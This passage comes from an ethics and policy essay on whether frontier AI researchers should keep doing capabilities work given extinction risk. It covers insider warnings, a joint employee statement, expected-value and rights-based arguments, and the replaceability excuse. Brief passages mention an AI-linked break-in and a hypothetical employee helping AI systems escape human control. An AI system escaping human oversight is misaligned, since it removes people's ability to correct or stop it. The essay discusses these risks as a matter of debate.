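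Other staff have to decide what to say without knowing which account is true. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. In their letter to the board, the researchers asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help most with the kind of contact that got the three into trouble. A researcher who wants only to say "I think this could kill us all" can avoid much of that danger by saying it openly and leaving out anything learned in confidence.

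### "Pacing the Frontier"

Speaking in a group is safer still. On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of several frontier labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They said that leading companies thought automated AI research might be close, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" frontier development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

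A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that day has 1,134 signatories. They include Nanda, Hubinger, Wang, Williams and Coxon, as well as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Of these, 267 withheld their names, almost a quarter, and only 70 added a public comment. The total soon reached 1,224. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced a count from the evening of 28 July for the three companies with the most signatories:

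| Company | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are based on LinkedIn staff counts, which include salespeople and recruiters. Wang later guessed that 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees had signed, about twice the 4% share for the three companies combined.

Nanda guessed that fewer than 50 employees would be willing to ask governments to shut down every lab, including their own. The thousand-plus signatures don't refute that guess, because the signatories made a far milder request. Signing also carried little risk, because Anthropic endorsed the request and OpenAI helped to shape its wording, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

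A signature also doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since the statement never mentions extinction. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Gao signed because he thought people had to coordinate one to survive. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, commented that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

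Soares called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". The statement opens by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. He compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, and who begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz shared some of Soares's regrets but thought blunter wording would have lost many signatures. Both can be right. A vague statement with a thousand names shows that worry about the pace of AI is common in the labs, even though it doesn't show exactly what the signers think, as a blunt one with twenty names would. Someone like Elin can sign the vague statement and add a comment saying what it leaves out.

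### What changed after people spoke

The best experimental evidence on warnings comes from three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. This is strong evidence against critics' common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. It is weaker evidence on whether warnings lead to action, because the experiments measured attitudes after people had read some headlines. The results also don't show whether a warning from a lab employee works better than one from a professor.

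Polls after September 2026 show that many Americans were worried about AI. In October Scripps News reported an AP-NORC poll in which most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll at the November midterm elections said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use could have given the same answer as one afraid of extinction. Americans had also wanted slower development years earlier. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. Showing that Coxon and his colleagues changed public opinion would require asking similar people the same question just before and just after they spoke.

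Politicians were busier. A week after the resignation, Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided over regulation even within their own parties. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill later that month. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and that on the same day the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, but in December Lau and colleagues described the party's plans for AI as still unclear.

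Much of this had started earlier. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and two members of Congress released a 269-page draft bill that would require audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called the federal expansion unprecedented. In the week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, members of Congress introduced a bill on testing frontier models and another on shutting down the most powerful ones, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 4 September, four days before Coxon resigned, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree a framework for pacing development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

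Company leaders had also supported pacing before Coxon resigned. Amodei had signed the July statement, and Altman told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. The *Wall Street Journal* investigation, however, dates both men's support to after the resignation.

The July break-in at Hugging Face makes it especially hard to tell whether researchers' warnings lead to laws. It alarmed politicians directly and rattled Altman, and METR's report on it was, in Coxon's words, "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him, days before he resigned. If an event frightens both researchers and legislators, laws will tend to follow warnings even when the warnings changed nobody's mind. But the warnings may still have had an effect, because without insiders to explain it, the incident might have passed as an ordinary hack.

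The easiest effect to trace is on other researchers. Coxon had signed the July statement along with more than a thousand others, and hardly anyone noticed. When he resigned and said plainly what he feared, Hubinger, Marks and others soon spoke up too. Soares had predicted something like this, arguing that if a few people spoke plainly, it would be easier for their colleagues to do the same.

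## Whether researchers may expose everyone to a risk of extinction

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi reaching a canal just as the bridge starts to rise for a ship. The driver asks the passenger and two relatives in the back whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four of them. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would decline.

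The driver in this story hides nothing, and a researcher who tells the public that AI might kill everyone is just as open, but admitting to a danger doesn't give anyone permission to create it.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was writing about whether Sam Altman should release OpenAI's next model. He noted three differences from the taxi. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI so neatly, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thought all three strengthened the case for restraint. The higher stakes do so less clearly than the other two, because AI could also do vastly more good than saving five minutes, and much of the disagreement about a duty to desist is about how much that good can justify.

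### The argument in premises

1. Capabilities research adds to the risk that AI will kill everyone.
2. The people at risk haven't agreed to it.
3. They don't stand to gain enough from the research to justify the risk.
4. It is wrong to add to a risk of killing people who haven't agreed to it and don't stand to gain enough to justify it.
5. So capabilities research is wrong, and researchers have a duty to stop doing it.

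Whether premise 1 is true of a particular researcher depends partly on how much their work adds, which is a separate question. Some people reject the premise altogether. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he still condemns companies whose staff believe they can and carry on. His position is consistent because blame depends largely on what people believe they are doing.

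Premise 2 is currently true. Philosophers disagree about the remaining premises, 3 and 4, because nearly everything people do puts somebody else at some risk.

### When people may put each other at risk

One approach is to weigh expected deaths against expected benefits and choose the action with the best balance. In the taxi example, a 1% chance of four deaths is an expected loss of 0.04 lives. If the four have 40 years left on average, that is more than a year and a half of life, which far outweighs the five minutes each of them would save.

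The same method can put a price on a risk of extinction. When US government agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a 1% risk of extinction costs each person over $100,000, and a 10% risk costs each person over $1 million. AI could conceivably bring benefits that large, so the method doesn't rule out either risk. It also gives no weight in itself to whether people agreed to the risk, or to whether the people who benefit are the ones in danger.

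Häggström distrusts such calculations when the probability is as tiny as one in a million, but a researcher who thinks the chance is 1% or 10% can't dismiss them for that reason.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick explained why it is hard to base a rule against endangering other people's lives without permission on individual rights. If even the smallest chance of killing somebody violates their rights, nobody may drive a car. Allowing small chances requires a cut-off, and the idea of a right gives no reason to set it at one in a thousand rather than one in a million. Nozick considered letting people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. That works for a dented car, but nobody can compensate the dead, and extinction would leave no survivors to compensate.

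A defender of rights can still judge large risks without an exact cut-off. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Measured in expected deaths, a 1% chance of extinction equals about 70 years of road accidents, and a 10% chance equals about 700 years. If ordinary driving is somewhere near the limit of the risk people may impose on each other without asking, both of these risks are far beyond it.

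Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, tries to explain why driving is acceptable. He starts with a right not to be put at risk by others and asks what can override it. In a 2003 paper he proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but they all get to travel, and pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries.

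AI research is a much less equal exchange. A farmer in Malawi faces the same chance of extinction as a pretraining researcher in San Francisco, but he imposes no comparable danger on the researcher and owns no shares in the lab. If the chance of extinction were 1%, governments might make the exchange fair by guaranteeing everyone a share of the new medicines and wealth. If it were 10%, the guarantee would have to be good enough for a healthy young person to accept a one-in-ten chance of death in return. Nobody has offered either guarantee, so the present arrangement fails Hansson's test.

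Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether an action fits principles that no one could reasonably reject. They compare the objections of individuals, so small benefits to millions of people can't add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one. They disagree about whether to judge those objections before or after the outcome is known.

An example from Johann Frick, who favours judging beforehand, shows the difference. A million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Judging beforehand favours the second vaccine, which any loving parent would choose, although about 1,000 children will die. If we judge afterwards, the first vaccine is the right choice, because each child who dies has a much stronger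 complaint than a living child with a paralysed leg.

Contractualists who judge a risk by the harm people actually suffer would treat a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction alike, since being killed is just as bad for the victim however unlikely it was. But someone who dies of a cancer that AI would have cured also loses their life. To give the first victim's complaint more weight, a contractualist has to hold, as most people do, that killing people is harder to justify than failing to save them.

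For those who judge a risk before its outcome is known, its size and each person's age both matter. Suppose a government can launch superintelligence now with a 10% chance of extinction, or wait five years and launch it with a 5% chance. A ten-year-old will almost certainly survive the wait, which cuts her risk of losing about 65 years of ordinary life by five percentage points. An 80-year-old has roughly a one-in-three chance of dying during those five years, so if superintelligence would cure ageing, he is safer with an immediate launch. If the starting risk were 1%, waiting could reduce it by at most one percentage point, and his objection to the delay would be harder to answer.

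If we consider only their chances, the old man has the stronger complaint even at 10%. The girl can reply that other people's project might kill her if it launched early, while a delay would leave him with the dangers he already faces. This is a serious reply, but it depends on a moral difference between killing and failing to save.

### What people might gain

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman offering a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. Nobody would buy it for the cooking. Smith suggests that some people build AI because they hope it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them.

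Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many people to the danger, turns that hope into a detailed argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He points out that everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may sensibly accept a dangerous operation because refusing it is also deadly. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure every disease, reverse ageing, and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics.

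Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so the gamble is worth taking at any risk below about 97%.

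That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom often uses a discount rate of 3%, which makes each year count 3% less than the one before. Adding that rate to the annual chance of death in each case (0.07% with superintelligence and 2.5% without) gives

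1 − (0.07% + 3%) / (2.5% + 3%) = 44%

Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Including that reluctance in his model leads to more cautious conclusions.

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any given year. Suppose the AI's only benefit is that incomes grow by 10% a year, and it carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Based on what Americans pay to avoid danger, Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and risks 1% of the value of life, so it is worth having until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

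That point comes eventually, because richer people have more to lose and less need of extra money. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, it takes 40 years. Incomes would by then have grown more than 50-fold, and the chance of extinction along the way would be

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%

SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* reports that Jones began with rough calculations out of curiosity and that the answer surprised him.

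The answer is very different if extra money loses its value more quickly. On one standard assumption, under which even limitless wealth adds only a limited amount of wellbeing, society should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* likewise finds that a planner in this case should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. But as Bostrom notes, the acceptable risk in Jones's model is far higher if AI also lowers death rates. Someone with ten houses gains little from an eleventh, but would still gain a great deal from an extra decade of healthy life.

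Advanced AI might also protect people from other catastrophes. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. He argued that humanity faces so many other threats that he would accept this risk in the hope that AI would avert them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

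### Whether the gains justify the risk

These calculations show that taking a 10% chance of extinction isn't obviously bad for the people now alive, if success would bring them centuries of healthy life. Pointing to the 830 million expected deaths isn't enough to answer Bostrom. But his argument has several weaknesses as a defence of capabilities research.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but the practical alternative is usually to launch later. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom accepts that timing is the real issue. In his fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is shorter when safety research moves very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

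Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after superintelligence becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would, and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For a capabilities researcher, speeding up the first stage is a good idea only if somebody enforces the pause, and in a race the company that gets there first may not dare to stop. Bostrom also writes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

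The comparison with surgery is also incomplete, because surgeons normally operate on patients who have agreed and who will benefit if all goes well, whereas Bostrom's patient stands for billions of people with different interests. He recognises that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. He also suggests that giving priority to the worst off would favour moving faster. Perhaps it would, but healthy children would then be exposed to the risk partly for the sake of people who are old, sick or poor.

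Newport thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that work unsupervised for long periods with powerful tools. He argues that companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost no expected revenue, because most of what customers want from AI doesn't need them. This is a good reply to anyone who defends the race because it brings better software or office assistants. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, because nobody knows whether weaker systems could cure ageing.

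Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the argument of Bostrom's paper in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). A researcher can rely on that argument only if they believe that success would give many people very long lives, that further delay would reduce the risk very little, and that somebody will be able to pause development at the end. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs only weaker versions of these beliefs, because delay could remove less danger. A researcher who puts it at 10% and is unsure of any of these beliefs has strong reason to stop speeding up AI development.

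### How future generations change the answer

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counted only people alive today. When he posted the paper online, he added that other important factors would matter in deciding the best timing overall. In 2003, by contrast, he argued that if everyone who might ever live counts equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

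Extinction would also rule out everyone who might live later. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future humans, more than a million times the present population. If they matter as much as people alive now, even a thousand extra years of life for everyone alive today would be a small gain compared with the loss from extinction.

That doesn't mean waiting forever, because something else might wipe out humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the dangers that build up during a delay. Waiting another year improves humanity's chances if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the chance of another catastrophe that year. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) put that chance at roughly 0.1% a year. A year's delay would need to cut the AI risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, a seventh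 of the cut needed when only people alive today count.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could still be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people should accept more risk than that, because they may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. So a researcher's willingness to gamble may partly reflect their wish to live for centuries.

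In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks the argument for restraint doesn't need to count distant generations, because AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years. But he objects to leaving those generations out, because people alive today care about them. He criticizes Bostrom for calculating what would be good for people without looking at what they want. Many want their grandchildren to have children and their culture to survive. He suspects most would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 for the chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives, but only relatives who are already alive.

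### The charge that some would trade humanity for happy machines

Counting future beings makes human extinction look worse only if those beings would be human, or if nothing else of value would replace humanity. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attacked people who he thinks might accept machines as a replacement. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, whoever enjoys it. If AI systems could be conscious, far happier than people and far more numerous, a total utilitarian might have to prefer a universe full of them to one with humans in it.

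Hendrycks argues that such views are common at AI companies. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% welcome it because they think AI would be fitter to survive. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

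Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and some of Hendrycks's evidence about particular people at Anthropic is about whom they married or shared a house with, which is poor evidence of what anyone would sacrifice. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names endorse extinction. He worries about a choice between guaranteed human survival and a chance of much more wellbeing overall. For example, if the public voted to keep AI under human control, an employee who thought this would mean losing trillions of happy machine lives might be tempted to help the machines escape that control.

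Utilitarians can answer much of this in their own terms. Hendrycks links utilitarianism to the effective altruism movement, and some effective altruists responded in an online discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. Readers there pointed out that AI might feel nothing, or might suffer. One argued that anyone who wants a universe of happy machines must first solve alignment, since an AI with the wrong goals has no reason to make anybody happy. Another complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as mistaken because he dislikes its conclusions, although impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves.

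Hendrycks quotes Matthew Adelstein as favouring handing control to reflective AI systems. Two months earlier, writing under his pen name, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), Adelstein had called extinction a serious risk but argued that making AI go well involves much more than avoiding it. Hendrycks also criticises Bostrom, who had co-written a paper exploring a future in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the rest. But Bostrom's 2026 argument for moving quickly leaves out machine welfare and rests entirely on benefits to living people.

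Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejected a related charge in November, after Axios reported that some of his staff thought humanity should hand certain decisions to superintelligence. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Neither he nor Adelstein was responding to Hendrycks, and Amodei's statement is about who should govern, so it doesn't show how much risk to human life he thinks a better future would justify.

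Hendrycks hasn't shown that many researchers would make this trade. But if one did, people would bear the danger for the benefit of machines. Premise 3 is about what the people at risk stand to gain, so no amount of machine happiness could refute it. A utilitarian would have to reject premise 4 instead, and hold that it can be right to risk killing people for someone else's benefit.

### Whether a vote could make the risk permissible

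If everyone freely agreed to the risk, premise 2 would be false, but among eight billion people somebody will always refuse. Häggström notes that giving each person a veto would stop nearly every large engineering project, not only AI. He cites Hansson's view, in a 2006 paper, that anything short of a veto shouldn't count as informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. So Häggström asks for collective approval. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and he thinks building superintelligence should need the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

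Democracies already expose people to dangers they voted against, for example by building nuclear power stations. The losers usually accept this because they can campaign to reverse the decision, go to court or move away. None of these would be possible after extinction, so a bare majority seems too little to justify risking it. And a vote in the United States alone would consult only about 4% of the people at risk.

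People don't agree to a 10% chance of death by using Claude to write emails, and a country doesn't agree to it just because its legislature hasn't yet passed a ban. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction, even while scientists disagree about the probability. If they are right, a government that does nothing is failing in a duty, so its inaction can't count as permission. The limited evidence available points towards refusal, since large majorities of Americans have told pollsters that they want slower development.

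Amodei has said that AI should answer to democratic processes. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he also argued that governments, society, companies and individuals should share the decision about how much AI does on its own, rather than leave it to a single decision-maker. Sharing the decision may be sensible for self-driving cars or drug design, where one group's mistake needn't be fatal for everyone else. But when the risk is extinction, a company that shares in the decision can expose everyone by going ahead while the others are still deliberating.

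Real approval would need at least a clear question, an honest account of the danger and a genuine chance to say no. It would also need conditions, such as a limit on the risk and an independent body to check that developers stayed within it. Voters might reasonably accept a 1% risk on those terms in exchange for a promise that they too would live longer. But adults would also be deciding for the roughly 30% of the world's people who are under 18. Parents may consent to a dangerous operation for a sick child, but not to one on a healthy child for someone else's benefit.

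A favourable vote would make a large difference to a researcher who objects mainly to a few companies deciding for everybody. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the risk violates the rights of those who voted no. It also wouldn't help if voters had accepted a 2% risk on the advice of official experts and the researcher had good grounds for thinking it was 20%, because they wouldn't have agreed to a risk that large.

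## The reply that someone else would do the work

Many capabilities researchers would agree that nobody should expose the world to a 10% chance of extinction, but would deny that their own work makes any difference to it. Dev, who does capabilities research and puts the risk at 20%, might argue as follows:

1. If I leave, the lab will hire someone who does the same work equally well and equally soon.
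2. So the risk of extinction will be the same whether I stay or go.
3. It isn't wrong to do dangerous work if the danger would be just as great without me.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to stay.

Premise 1 is a claim about hiring, and premise 3 is a moral claim. The argument needs both.

### Replacing a researcher and replacing a company

"Someone else would do it" can mean that another person would take Dev's job, or that another company would build the same AI if his employer stopped. These claims need separate evidence. Even if rivals would quickly overtake any lab that closed, that wouldn't show that Dev's lab could easily replace him.

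An employer is unlikely to find a perfect replacement for a skilled researcher. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, once used replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the work anyway, as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for having presented the idea too simply. An employer that loses its first choice may find nobody suitable at the same salary and leave the post empty. If it does hire someone else, that person will probably be worse at the job. And if replaceability halves the harm that a person does in a very harmful job, they still do a lot of harm.

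Salaries suggest the same thing. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay from late 2026, describes good AI researchers as worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable. A company has little reason to pay someone that much if the next candidate would do the job just as well for far less, though it may also want to keep them from joining a rival. An engineer who does routine work in a large team is much easier to replace. So the claim that someone else would do the work is strongest for the people whose work matters least and weakest for the senior researchers who Marks thinks are the most worried.

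Replacements also usually leave jobs that someone else must fill, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* Suppose that Farah leaves Google DeepMind to take Dev's job, DeepMind replaces her with an academic, and the university appoints a new graduate. Dev's old lab may be hardly affected, but the AI industry has lost Dev and gained the academic. If Dev moves to another frontier lab, the industry loses nobody. And if Farah used to do safety research, his departure may mean that less of that research gets done, which is a real reason to hesitate.

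The claim is stronger when it is about companies, and it is the labs' own reason for continuing. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* reports that some people fear rivals would secretly break even a mutual agreement to slow down. In May 2026 a commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint walkout, used benchmark scores to estimate that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. If that is right, closing the leading lab would delay the most advanced AI by a few months at most, and a less careful company might then be in front. *A frontier AI company should shut down* accepts that a closure probably wouldn't cause a general slowdown, but argues that racing ahead with a little safety research on the side is even less likely to work.

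Companies have less excuse for continuing if their rivals are willing to stop too. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that AI companies must slow down. Huamani reported that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. If all four meant it, none of their companies can still say that the other three would carry on. But Anthropic and OpenAI feared that an agreement between them might break competition law, and Chinese companies hadn't promised anything. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon thought that the Hugging Face break-in had made agreements between American labs more feasible, but that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

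A lab that loses Dev may be able to give part of his work to AI agents. But while agents still need direction, someone who directs hundreds of them well gets far more done than someone who directs them badly, so losing that person could hurt a lab more than it used to. Once agents can direct themselves, a lab may not need a replacement at all. *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* puts the start of that change as early as 2027. Dev can't excuse the work he does before then on the grounds that agents will later be able to replace him. And if his job is to automate AI research, his excuse would rest on a change he is helping to bring about.

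### A worked example

Suppose Dev's lab employs 1,000 capabilities researchers who contribute equally, and it sets the pace for the whole industry. Dev's share of a year's progress is then a thousandth of a year, or about 8.8 hours. If a replacement would contribute all but one hour of that, Dev brings dangerous AI forward by one hour by staying for the year.

Suppose also that reaching dangerous AI a year sooner adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction, because people have less time to learn how to control it. There are 8,760 hours in a year. Among 8.2 billion people, the expected toll of Dev's hour is

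0.01 × (1 / 8,760) × 8,200,000,000 ≈ 9,400 deaths

Dev's hour has roughly one chance in 876,000 of making the difference between survival and extinction, and otherwise it kills nobody. The figure of about 9,400 deaths is an average over those two possibilities.

The result changes in proportion to each input:

| Change to the example | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| No change | 9,400 |
| A year's acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points | 940 |
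| A year's acceleration adds 5 percentage points | 47,000 |
| The replacement is 99% as productive as Dev | 820 |
| The replacement is half as productive | 41,000 |
| The lab can't fill the post | 82,000 |
| A year's acceleration lowers the risk by 1 percentage point | −9,400 |

Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so 9,400 is not a credible estimate. The example still shows how replaceable Dev would have to be. If a year's acceleration adds one percentage point, his expected toll falls below one death only if he speeds things up by less than 0.4 seconds, so it isn't nearly enough that someone else would do the work almost as well.

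A more serious difficulty, shown in the last row of the table, is that acceleration may reduce the risk if it puts a more careful company ahead. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in a 2025 online discussion that they thought their work reduced existential risk, but that there was about a 25% chance it was a horrible mistake. At those odds, the work does good on average only if the benefit if they are right is more than a third as large as the harm if they are wrong.

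The example also leaves out the benefits of having AI sooner. If advanced AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million deaths a year, Dev's hour saves about 6,800 people, and the net toll falls to around 2,500 deaths. If a year's acceleration adds only half a percentage point to the risk, the result is a net gain of about 2,200 lives. This calculation treats killing people and failing to save them as equally bad, and it counts only people now alive.

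Finally, Dev's lab might not be the leader. Speeding up a company that is six months behind by an hour may not affect when dangerous AI first arrives, unless the company's discoveries spread or the leader speeds up in response.

### Small shares of a large harm

In the example, Dev adds about one in a million to each person's chance of death, comparable to the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres. The philosopher Jonathan Glover argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) against the idea that something so slight can't matter morally.

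Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel uneasy about this, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought this excuse absurd. He argued that if a hundred beans matter, one bean must count as a hundredth of that harm, even if nobody notices losing it.

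In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a case in which the harm is even harder to divide among the people who cause it. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current passing through each of a thousand victims. No single press makes anyone's pain noticeably worse, but by the end all the victims are in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, Dev has to ask what he and other capabilities researchers do together, as well as what he does alone.

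Shelly Kagan thought that ordinary reasoning about probabilities could explain most such cases. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), he considered a shop that orders 25 more chickens each time it sells 25. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering one, which works out to one extra chicken on average. Kagan argued that Parfit's torturers must face thresholds too, because a thousand presses couldn't make a victim feel worse if no single press ever did.

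Extinction could depend on a threshold of this kind. Suppose a lab will launch superintelligence in March 2029, and safety researchers will finish a reliable way to control it at about the same time. Dev's hour of work matters only if it moves the launch from just after they finish to just before. That is very unlikely, but if it happens, everyone dies, so even the small chance matters a lot.

Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan's argument in a reply published the same year. Pain may get worse so gradually that no particular press makes it start to feel worse, just as there is no particular hair whose loss makes a man bald. Even where thresholds exist, she argued, a person's chance of reaching one may be too small for the average effect to be as large as Kagan's argument requires. The first objection has little force here, because extinction either happens or doesn't. The second could help Dev.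 If his managers decide when to launch by watching their competitors, finishing his work an hour early may only mean that the finished model waits an hour longer for release. But one good idea of his could let the lab start a training run a month sooner. Without evidence of how much slack the schedule has, the average is his best estimate, but someone who knows their lab's schedule well might reasonably use a different one.

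None of this yet answers the claim that Dev is replaceable. If one of Glover's bandits stays at home, each villager keeps a bean. But if a spare bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who drops out, the villagers lose that bean too. Dev's excuse is that someone else would do the work, as the spare bandit would, so Glover's point about fractions isn't enough to refute it.

### MacAskill's defence of harmful jobs

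In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found 80,000 Hours, made the most careful case that replaceability can justify taking a harmful job. He imagines a graduate, Sophie, who wants to do as much good as possible. If she works as a charity doctor and saves ten lives a week, but the next candidate would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives away most of her salary, the company emits no more carbon than it would have with another engineer, but charities receive money they wouldn't otherwise get. He argues that even the people most vulnerable to climate change would want her to take the job if they understood this.

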